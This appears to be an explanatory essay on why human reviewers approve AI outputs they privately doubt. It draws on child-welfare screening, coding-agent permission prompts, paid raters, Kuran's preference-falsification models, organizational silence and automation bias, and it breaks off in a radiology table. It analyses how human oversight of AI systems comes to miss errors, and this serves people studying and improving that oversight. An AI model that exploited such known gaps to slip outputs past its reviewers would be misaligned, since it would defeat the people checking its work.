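# Why human reviewers may endorse AI outputs they privately doubt

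## What an approval records and what it leaves out

In human review of AI outputs, a person must approve, change or reject what an AI system produces before it takes effect, or record how good it is. Legislators have come to rely on such review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to limit the dangers that technical safeguards cannot remove. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it.

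An approval is a reviewer's recorded verdict that an output may stand, whatever the reviewer privately thinks of it. An objection is any recorded disagreement, from a logged doubt to an outright rejection, and an override is an objection that replaces the AI's decision with the reviewer's own. A reviewer with serious doubts and a reviewer with none leave the same entry when they approve an output, so even a thousand approvals give an organization no direct evidence of what its reviewers thought.

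### A caseworker, a developer and a rater

Since 2016, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses administrative records, such as earlier reports about the same family, to produce a score from 1 to 20. The model behind the score estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the staff make decisions, based on observing them at work. A call screener gathers the facts, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then receives the case report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision. Either may disagree with the score, but a supervisor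 must go through an override process to dismiss a report that scored 18 or more.

Under the rules the county described in 2024, the software also fills in some answers in advance. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can change these defaults, and the county says they regularly do. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day.

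It is hard to say when a score like this is wrong. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, puts a child with the top score of 20 at a 48 percent chance of removal within two years. By the tool's own estimate, slightly more than half of the highest-scoring children will not be removed in that time, so no single outcome can show that a score was mistaken. A family with a long history may also correctly score high even when the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect under state law. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) therefore insist that trusting the tool is different from following it. A screener can follow a score while doubting it, or set one aside without thinking it mistaken.

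Review is quicker for the many software developers who now use coding agents, programs that plan and carry out software tasks on their own. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) described one such agent that, by default, asked for permission before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The developer reads a line or two and allows or refuses the action. Fewer developers see these prompts now. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August, new sessions on several plans would send each action to an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

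Developers vary widely in how carefully they review an agent's finished code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Few watched an agent while it ran. They did most of their checking afterwards, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer reported reading and approving every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration. Both end up accepting the agent's work, and the acceptance doesn't show how carefully they checked it.

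A paid rater judges a model's answer, and the judgment is recorded as a measure of the answer's quality. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025). Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that OpenAI also pays trainers for similar work. Workers at GlobalLogic, one of Google's contractors, told the Guardian that pay starts at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for more senior "super raters" (the article appears in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Many of them work to tight deadlines under guidelines that change quickly, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

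The instructions raters receive matter as much as their pay. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, raters could judge some answers from what they already knew or from a quick web search, and the guidelines did not require a rigorous fact check. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes an example from the training documents in which raters had to assess the chatbot's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A good mark under those instructions means that the answer looked right to someone who glanced at it. Anyone who later takes the mark to mean that the dose was verified is mistaken, though the rater did nothing wrong.

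### Noticing, believing and saying

Each of these verdicts merges three steps. The reviewer has to notice a sign that something may be wrong, come to believe that the output is wrong, and say so. One of the Allegheny screeners described a case to Kawakami and colleagues that shows all three. A family had received a high score, apparently because the tool had counted the father's records. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child (noticing), concluded that the score overstated the danger (believing), and the staff overrode it (saying).

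In the same case, the screener could have overlooked where the father was, noticed but assumed that the tool had already allowed for it, or been sure that the score was too high and still let it pass to avoid the override process. The entry in the file would be the same in all three situations.

Researchers who study oversight divide it in much the same way. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting a cue, interpreting it, and being able to intervene, which includes having the authority and being willing to use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that a reviewer who knows of a risk also needs the power to act on it, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. They suspect, but did not test, that paperwork can undermine that intention, because reviewers who must file a report after every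 override may let an output stand if they expect to have no good explanation.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It affects reviewers before they have formed any objection. Private doubt is a belief, held at the moment of approving, that the output has a material chance of being wrong. A developer who allows a command despite thinking it has a one in five chance of causing trouble has private doubt in this sense, but a developer who puts the chance at one in a million does not.

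Other terms describe differences between what people think and what they say. Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. Organizational silence occurs when many members of an organization withhold concerns because they think speaking up is dangerous or useless. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately disagree with a position but believe that most of the others accept it. For instance, every rater on a team might think the guidelines reward bad answers but assume the other raters are content with them.

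### Two teams with the same record

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Each team objects to 30 outputs, and 20 of those objections are correct. Team A's reviewers noticed 40 of the errors but reported only 20, because every rejection required a written justification and an awkward talk with a manager. Team B's reviewers noticed 20 errors and reported them all. For simplicity, the example assumes that reviewers who noticed an error believed it was one, and that nobody had unspoken doubts about correct outputs.

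| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Errors noticed | 40 | 20 |
| Errors noticed and reported | 20 | 20 |
| Errors noticed but not reported | 20 | 0 |
| Errors never noticed | 10 | 30 |
| Correct outputs objected to | 10 | 10 |
| Outputs approved | 970 | 970 |
| Errors among the approved outputs | 30 | 30 |

The number of errors a team catches is the number present, times the share it notices, times the share of those it reports. For Team A that is 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20. For Team B it is 50 × 0.4 × 1 = 20. The log contains only the product, so a manager who reads it will think the teams are equally good and will probably give them the same remedy.

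The two teams need different remedies. If the manager makes objecting safe and easy, Team A will report all 40 errors it notices, but Team B will still report only 20. If the manager instead invests in training and better tools, and Team B learns to notice 40 errors, it will report all 40. Team A would gain little from the same investment. Even if its reviewers noticed all 50 errors, they would report only 25 as long as they kept quiet about half.

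The problem is even harder without the assumption about belief. Team A's reviewers might have noticed 40 oddities and then convinced themselves that 20 were fine, reasoning that the AI must have had reasons they could not see. The log would be the same, but those reviewers would have no doubts left to report, so making it safer to object would not help.

A manager could measure how often reviewers object to mistakes by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the outputs. If these were about as hard to spot as the real errors, both teams would object to roughly four in ten. This would help the manager estimate how many errors got through, which the log alone does not show, but it would not distinguish Team A from Team B. To do that, somebody has to find out what the reviewers thought when they approved, for example by asking them in confidence. Cognitive forcing makes reviewers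 think for themselves, for example by having them record a judgment before they see the AI's. It is aimed chiefly at errors like the 30 that Team B never noticed.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

When most outputs are right, most approvals should be right too, so the approval rate tells us very little about the quality of the review. Both teams approved 97 percent of what they saw, but that alone doesn't show inattention, because a flawless team would have approved 95 percent, or 950 of the 1,000 outputs. A team that objected to 50 outputs at random would also have approved 95 percent, and would on average have caught two or three of the 50 errors.

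Published approval rates are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97 percent of the commands were safe, developers who studied every one could approve the same share. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they are clearly willing to refuse some things. But a developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between the two rates is a poor measure of attention.

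A low approval rate does not prove that review is good either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that frequent correction is not necessarily desirable oversight, and therefore recommends that auditors look at rejection and correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend and a close reading of individual cases.

There are four competing explanations for high approval rates when outputs contain errors. Reviewers may hide their doubts because objecting would take time, hurt their standing or create more work. They may sincerely believe the AI is right when it is wrong, because they relied on its recommendation instead of checking for themselves. They may have doubts but reasonably defer because the AI is right more often than they are. Or the organization may have designed the sign-off as a formality, requiring it to satisfy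 a rule or obtain a signature without giving reviewers the means to check anything.

More than one of these can be true of the same office, or even of the same person on the same day. They also don't match the division between the two teams. Team A kept quiet because objecting was risky, which makes it a case of hidden doubt. If its reviewers had kept quiet because their doubts usually turned out to be unfounded, the numbers in the table would be the same for these 1,000 outputs, but making objection safer would have changed very little.

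## The view that reviewers hide their doubts

Team A's reviewers reported only half of the errors they noticed, because objecting had downsides for them. Two bodies of research explain how this could happen in an office. Economists and sociologists have studied people who support in public what they reject in private, and management researchers have studied employees who know about a problem and don't tell the boss. Little of this work concerns AI, but it can show that people hide doubts on a large scale and how they come to do so. Whether reviewers of AI outputs do the same depends on how closely their situation resembles those studied.

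### What a person weighs before speaking

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, set out to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1978–79 surprised even their leaders. He starts by distinguishing a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the position they take in front of others.

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Timur Kuran names three payoffs that people weigh when they choose what to say. Cass Sunstein explains them in his review for The New Republic. Intrinsic utility is what a person gains from the option itself. Reputational utility depends on how others react to the position they take. Expressive utility comes from saying what one really thinks, and people who hate bowing to pressure get a lot of it. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates the trade-off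 with a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who would privately choose 30, in a society that rewards people for saying 70, might declare 30 or 70 but will more likely settle somewhere in between.

For a reviewer, the intrinsic benefit is a good result, such as a safe child or a working program. The reputational benefit is being thought cooperative, or at least not difficult. The expressive benefit is having been honest. A reviewer who approves despite a serious doubt gives up some honesty, and perhaps a better result, to protect their reputation.

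The 1989 model is simpler because it leaves the intrinsic payoff out. Kuran reasons that one citizen among millions cannot change who governs, so only reputation and integrity (the earlier name for the expressive payoff) affect what a person says. Let x stand for how strongly someone privately favors the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S for the share of people they expect to support it publicly. The person sides with the opposition when

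F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F(S) is the standing a person gains by joining the opposition, f(1 − S) is the standing they gain by backing the government, and N is the satisfaction they get from acting with integrity. As more people join the opposition, F(S) rises and f(1 − S) falls. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of expected opposition at which they switch sides. This threshold is lower for people who privately favor change more strongly.

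Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reviewer who approves an output gains one point of standing for every tenth of the office that approves, and a reviewer who objects gains one point for every tenth that objects. When nobody objects, approving brings ten points and objecting brings none, so a reviewer who values honesty at four points stays quiet. Once 30 percent of the office objects, approving brings seven points and objecting brings three. The value of honesty now covers the four-point difference, and the reviewer is ready to object, so this reviewer's threshold is 30 percent. If the manager halves the standing at stake, the threshold falls to 10 percent, even though the reviewer's opinion of the output has not changed.

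### Ten reviewers and one changed threshold

Suppose ten reviewers use the same AI tool and can see how many of them have objected to it. Each will object once a certain percentage of the ten have done so. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent.

The reviewer with a threshold of 0 objects without waiting for anyone. That is 10 percent of the office, but the next two reviewers will object only once 20 percent have. Nobody else objects, and the office records one objector and nine people who seem content.

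If one of the two reviewers with a threshold of 20 percent had a threshold of 10 instead, the first objection would be enough for that reviewer to object too, bringing the total to 20 percent. The reviewer with a threshold of 20 would then object, making it 30 percent, and so on up to the reviewer with a threshold of 80, who would be the ninth to object. The last reviewer would stay silent, because the other nine make up only 90 percent of the office, which is below that reviewer's threshold.

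The table gives the number of reviewers willing to object at each level of objection, before and after the change.

| Share of the office already objecting | Willing to object, before | Willing to object, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 3 | 3 |
| 30% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 7 | 7 |
| 70% | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |

Only the 10 percent row differs. The average threshold has fallen from 47 to 46 percent, and the number of objectors has risen from one to nine.

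*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) retells a similar example that the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978. Each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, everybody ends up acting. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person ever acts, even though the crowd's average willingness to act is almost the same. Macy and Evtushenko add an extreme case in which every member would act as soon as one other person did, so nobody acts because nobody will go first. In the same way, ten reviewers who were each waiting for someone else to object first would approve every output.

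### Why near-unanimous approval can be fragile

In the office with one objector, nine objectors would also be a stable number, because each would have enough company to keep objecting. The same ten people, with the same opinions of the tool, can therefore settle at either one objector or nine, depending on what they expect of one another. A believable rumor that two colleagues were about to object would be enough to start others objecting.

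Kuran measures this kind of fragility as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expectations needed to set it off. For the ten reviewers, the shift is 80 percentage points and the jump is 10, so the fragility is 70 out of a possible 100, though a manager reading the log would not see it.

The log can also stay the same while reviewers' opinion of the tool gets much worse. Suppose the AI starts making more mistakes, and every reviewer whose threshold was above 20 percent becomes so worried that it drops to 20. Nine people are now waiting for one more objection, but the office still has only one objector. Kuran likewise argues that discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but, in the model, cannot start one by itself. In Iran, most politically important people hurried to join the shah's new party when it was founded four years before the revolution, though many privately resented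 having to. A CIA study judged the country an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the shah left.

A small accident can make as much difference as a change of opinion. If the reviewer with a threshold of 30 percent objects by mistake, there are two objectors, and the two colleagues waiting for 20 percent join them. Objection then spreads to nine reviewers. Kuran also gives some people's public positions more weight than others', since an army lieutenant stationed in the capital has more influence than a peasant in a remote region. If the one objector were senior and the office gave that person as much weight as any three other reviewers, the objection would count for 25 percent of the total and would start to spread at once.

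This is why such changes are hard to predict. In *The Logic of Revolutions*, Kuran and Romero (2019) attribute the difficulty to two features of individual decisions to protest, which are that nobody can observe much of what drives them and that they depend on one another. Even a manager who knew the average threshold to within one percentage point would not know whether to expect one objector or nine.

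*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tested Kuran's model with computer simulations, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare. The exact thresholds are also an idealization, since real people hesitate, misjudge and act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko replaced each fixed threshold with a probability that rises smoothly as more people join. In the less noisy of their two main settings, a reviewer waiting for 20 percent of the group to object would have about a 12 percent chance of objecting in any given round when only 10 percent had. Cascades were then less likely to stall because one person was missing, and group behavior became more predictable. This effect was stronger in large groups, so an office of ten would benefit less than a workforce of thousands.

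When objections spread, the number of objectors is no better a guide to private opinion than the number of approvers was. The reviewer with a threshold of 80 percent may think the tool is fine and object only because approving has become embarrassing. Kuran noticed this in revolutions, where the crowds include people who privately preferred the old regime. A manager who saw objections rise from one to nine might conclude that the AI had suddenly got worse, when only one person's willingness to speak had changed.

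### Silence inside organizations

Most reviewers have a boss to worry about, rather than the whole society whose opinion worries Kuran's citizens. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why so many employees don't tell their superiors about problems they know of. They argued that many managers fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many also believe, usually without saying so, that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions at the top, create few channels for bad news and react badly when it reaches them. Employees talk to each other about these reactions and come to share the view that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

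That paper was theoretical. Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of these, 85 percent could recall at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They had kept quiet about such things as the competence of a colleague or supervisor, flaws in how the organization worked, and pay. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, for instance as troublemakers. Some feared damaging a relationship or being punished, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing. Because one occasion was enough to count toward the 85 percent, the interviews are better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do.

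In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson trace those reasons to beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and seldom test. People assume that a boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, having probably helped to create it, and that speaking up will hurt their careers. They also believe that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, and that they must not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain silence even after they accounted for employees' personalities and their bosses' behavior. An employee with a receptive manager may still keep quiet because of a belief picked up elsewhere, and so never find out whether it is wrong.

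The rule about solid data applies closely to AI review, because a reviewer's doubt often starts as a vague sense that something is off, while the tool produces a precise score. A call screener in Allegheny County who thinks a score of 18 is too high but cannot say why would break the rule by mentioning it. Sterz and colleagues had a similar worry about override reports.

### Fear and futility

Employees in this research generally keep quiet because they think speaking up will hurt them or because they think it won't change anything. A rater might be sure that the guidelines reward bad answers and not be afraid to say so, but see no point in telling a contractor that can't change them. Promising this rater protection from punishment would achieve very little, though a colleague who expected to lose shifts for complaining would need that promise.

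UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, an article for managers, connects the two reasons to two kinds of behavior. Voice means communicating ideas or concerns, and it depends mostly on whether people think they will have an impact. Silence means deliberately withholding them, and it depends mostly on whether people feel safe. The research that the article summarizes found that voice and silence are only very weakly correlated, so people who speak up a lot may still withhold a lot. The article does not give the correlation or name the studies.

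If that finding holds for AI review, reviewers who raise many objections may still be withholding others. A reviewer could correct 30 small mistakes in a month and never mention a suspicion that the tool treats one group of families unfairly. The corrections are easy to justify and obviously useful, but voicing the suspicion would mean criticizing a system that someone senior chose. An organization that counted objections would consider this reviewer one of its most outspoken employees.

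UNC Executive Development also disputes part of Morrison and Milliken's account. On its reading of recent research, managers often fail to ask for input less because they fear criticism than because they lack the authority to act on it and face short-term demands. Asking creates an expectation of change, so a manager who cannot deliver change may prefer not to ask. Many people who supervise the review of AI outputs are in this position. The head of a call-screening team did not build the screening tool, and a team leader at one of Google's contractors cannot retrain Google's model. Reviewers could come to see objecting as pointless even when their manager would welcome their objections.

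Kuran assumes in his 1989 model that each person's influence is negligible, so in effect every citizen already regards speaking up as a futile way to change the outcome. Whether they speak up depends on how strongly they privately favor change. The model therefore doesn't cover what would happen if an organization convinced its reviewers that their objections made a difference.

### When people misread one another

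People who hide their own views can easily forget that others may be hiding theirs. A reviewer who approves an output despite doubting it may still assume that nine colleagues who also approved it were sincere. If most reviewers in an office do this, most of them can privately doubt the tool while each feels alone in doubting it. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and it gives each doubter a further reason to keep quiet.

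Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured such a misreading and then corrected it in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for 17 sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

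Among these men, 87 percent agreed. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the figures, 23.5 percent chose the service, compared with 32 percent of those who had. The increase came from men who had not overestimated their neighbors' support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent. Among men who had overestimated it, sign-ups fell from 31 to 28 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicts this difference between the two groups' responses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

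Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again and obtained usable answers from 381. Among those who had seen the figures, 16 percent said their wife had since applied for a job outside the home, against 6 percent of the others. The shares who said she had interviewed for one were 6 percent and 1 percent. The informed men's wives were also slightly more likely to be working outside the home (9.4 against 7.4 percent), but chance could explain that difference.

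The men may have told the researchers what they thought researchers wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men, in which 82 percent agreed with the statement about women's work when asked directly. Other respondents saw a list of statements and reported only how many they supported, so nobody could tell which. The researchers compared responses to lists with and without that statement and estimated support at 80 percent, almost the same figure. An organization could use this method to ask reviewers about doubts they would rather not have attributed to them.

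The team also worked with a survey company that was hiring about 300 women for a day. The women could make calls from home or, for 20 percent more pay, conduct interviews in shopping malls. Of the women who received no information, 18 percent chose the malls. Telling women that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home raised that share by 15 percentage points.

These are large effects for one piece of information, but a mistaken idea of what other people think was only one of the things holding the men back. Even after seeing how many of their neighbors agreed with them, about two thirds took the gift card. Some presumably had wives who did not want a new job, and others may have had reasons of their own.

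The misreading was greatest among men who rarely discussed the subject and very small among those who discussed it often. The misreading may also depend on the exact question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the original finding about women's work but found markedly different patterns on questions about its effects on the family. Reviewers might correctly judge their colleagues' views of an AI tool's accuracy but misjudge their views of the override rules.

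Correcting such a mistake would not necessarily start a wave of objections. Pluralistic ignorance concerns how many colleagues have private doubts, but the ten reviewers respond to how many have objected. All ten could learn in a confidential poll that everyone distrusts the tool and still wait for someone else to object first. Kuran expects the news to help, because people who learn how widespread the discontent is will also expect more people to voice it. In the office with one objector, the reviewers would have to conclude from the news that at least one more colleague was about to object.

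### Which conditions carry over to AI review

AI review has several of the conditions that produce hidden doubt. Reviewers' approvals are recorded without their doubts, and objecting can take time and damage their standing. Some reviewers also have few chances to discuss their judgments with others. A rater who works alone at home, through a contractor, may know less about what other raters think than the men in Riyadh knew about their neighbors' views. An approval is also weak evidence of belief, for a reason Kuran gives in *Private and Public Preferences*. Joining a riot shows that a person would rather riot than not, but it does not show what they want from the government. Similarly, approving an output shows only that the reviewer preferred approving it to the available alternatives.

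Preference falsification requires an audience, however, and a developer working alone with a coding agent may not have one. Refusing a command interrupts the work, but no colleague will think less of the developer for it. If the developer allows the command despite a doubt, impatience or a deadline is the more likely reason. The doubt is still hidden, but Kuran's theory does little to explain why. The theory becomes relevant when the developer's team has publicly committed to the agent, or when a manager tracks who is slow to use it.

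Even when reviewers have an audience, a cascade requires them to learn about each other's objections, and many never do. In an office that kept overrides confidential, the reviewer with a threshold of 0 would keep objecting without anyone else knowing. Approval rates there could stay high for years without being fragile in Kuran's sense, because nothing would set off a change.

The assumption that one person's influence is negligible carries over least well to AI review. A citizen protesting alone changes almost nothing, but a developer who refuses a command stops it. If the developer thinks there is a one in five chance that the command will destroy work worth 50 points, refusing it saves ten points on average, which justifies a delay worth three points. A rater may be equally worried about a bad answer, but if the company averages the marks of a thousand raters, one honest mark saves only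 about a hundredth of a point, and almost any inconvenience outweighs that. Rasmusen made a related criticism of Kuran's book, that people in small groups know their vote may decide the matter and may speak because they hope to influence the result.

Reviewers therefore differ in how closely they resemble Kuran's citizens. The rater resembles them most, and the Allegheny supervisor, who makes the final decision on a report, resembles them much less. The call screener falls in between, because the supervisor can overrule the screener's recommendation. All else being equal, reviewers with the power to decide need a stronger reason to hide a serious doubt, although a demanding override process or a hostile manager could give them one.

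The research on organizational silence is also limited, because it mostly concerns employees who have bad news for a superior. Telling a superior that the AI got one case wrong is often just part of a reviewer's job, and correcting a program doesn't risk offending a colleague. Telling the director who bought the tool that it is unreliable is much closer to what Milliken and her colleagues heard about in their interviews. On this reasoning, reviewers should be fairly willing to correct individual outputs and much less willing to report a pattern of failure. If so, a study that looked only at overrides would miss most of the doubts that reviewers withhold.

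### A judgment of fact

Kuran wrote mainly about political preferences, such as whether a country should remain a monarchy. An AI output usually raises a question of fact, such as whether a dose is correct or a program will run. In his New Republic review, Sunstein complains that the word "preferences" covers too many things, including both desires and beliefs about facts.

Social pressure can affect what people say about facts. Rasmusen cites the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people had to say which lines were the same length. The answer was obvious, but when the experimenter's confederates all gave the same wrong answer, the real subjects followed them in about a third of cases. If people will misreport something they can see clearly, they may also keep quiet about a questionable risk score.

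A doubt about a fact can also be proved right, which seldom happens with a political preference. If a developer objects to code that fails the next day, the developer looks good and the colleagues who approved it look careless. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage people to speak up, but that incentive is weak where errors are slow to surface. A screener who objects to a child-welfare score has little such incentive, because no single outcome can prove the score wrong.

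Doubts that reviewers report after an AI system fails publicly are weaker evidence of hidden doubt than doubts they recorded when they approved the output. Kuran observed that after a revolution, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime. Reviewers have a similar incentive after a public failure, since saying "I never trusted it" is more comfortable than admitting they were fooled.

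A private doubt is not necessarily better than the public verdict, either. Sunstein objects to Kuran's treatment of private preferences as the true ones, because what people say in public can reflect their considered judgment of what is right. A screener's unspoken feeling about a family might come from experience or from prejudice. If having to explain an override makes the screener drop a feeling they cannot defend, the requirement may prevent a mistake.

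The most important difference is that other people's approval is evidence about a fact. Rasmusen points out that people may conform because they trust others' judgment more than their own, as diners do when they let one person order for the table in a Korean restaurant. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an output is wrong, and then sees that a colleague has approved it. If the colleague approves 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones, the chance of an error falls to about 9 percent. A reviewer who then approves the output has changed their mind because of new evidence, not given in to pressure.

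If the colleague approves everything to avoid trouble, however, the approval contains no information and the chance of an error is still 30 percent. A frightened colleague's approval looks the same as a careful one's. A reviewer who mistakes the first for the second will drop a doubt they should have kept, and their own approval may then reassure the next person. Later reviewers can sincerely believe that the output is correct even though the first was hiding a doubt. Kuran also argues, in Sunstein's account, that people who find it distressing to hold an unpopular opinion may eventually give it up. An office could therefore begin with many hidden doubts and end with very few, without the AI becoming more reliable.

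## The view that reviewers come to believe the AI

On this view, most bad approvals are honest mistakes by reviewers who have no doubts to hide. They look at the output, or barely look at it, and think it is right. An office like this resembles Team B, which reported every error it noticed but missed most of them, so making it safer to object would not help.

Reviewers who hide their doubts would probably speak up if they had no boss to offend and no form to fill in, while reviewers who believe the AI would probably keep approving its mistakes. Laboratory experiments come fairly close to testing this, because participants have little to lose by disagreeing with the software, and they still often accept its mistakes.

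### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the early research concerned aviation. Psychologists who studied cockpit automation distinguished two kinds of error that automated aids can cause. A person makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a call screener might see a low score and overlook a danger described in the report. A person makes an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a developer might accept a faulty fix from an AI even though the test results on the same screen contradict it.

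*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that the research group published in 1999. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight sessions, 100 events on the map or gauges required them to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six of the events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that conflicted with the map or gauges. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

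Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although checking the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when it was right 94 percent of the time. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors, but as a group the students still followed most of its bad instructions. A survey that found reviewers skeptical of an AI tool would therefore be poor evidence that they were catching its mistakes.

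Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But these totals don't show the new errors that came with the aid.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

A student who saw that the gauge contradicted the computer and pressed the button anyway may have had a doubt, but one who never looked at the gauge had none. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave 70 other students written scenarios in which they imagined flying a plane. The plane's computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

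On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than weighing them and dismissing them. The evidence is indirect, since the scenarios involved different students, who had no joystick to distract them. But it suggests that people can follow bad advice without sensing that anything is wrong.

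Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and proposed a single explanation based on attention. In this field, complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. It appears when other tasks compete for people's attention, as when a developer is trying to finish a program while an agent asks for permission to run commands.

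A reliable system also gives reviewers few reasons to keep checking. Suppose a system is right 99 percent of the time and a reviewer carefully examines 50 of its outputs. The reviewer has about a 60 percent chance of finding no errors. The work will then seem wasted, and a reviewer who skips a few later checks will probably miss nothing. By the time a serious error appears, the reviewer may have stopped looking closely without ever deciding to trust the system completely.

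*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites evidence that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, perhaps because an output is hard to verify. A rater whose only task is judging answers may still accept a wrong drug dose if checking it would mean reading several medical sources.

Asking people to check may not solve the problem. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and half received the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the reminder nor the second person reduced errors. Teaching students about the two types of error lowered the average number of errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events as before. Knowing that an aid can give bad instructions may prompt people to check its instructions, but it does not help them recognize when to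 look for a problem the aid has not mentioned.

### Looking closely and still agreeing

Reviewers can also go wrong while paying close attention. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. A radiologist who has just read that a scan looks harmless may examine every part of it and still interpret an ambiguous shadow as harmless.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard reporting scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

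| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

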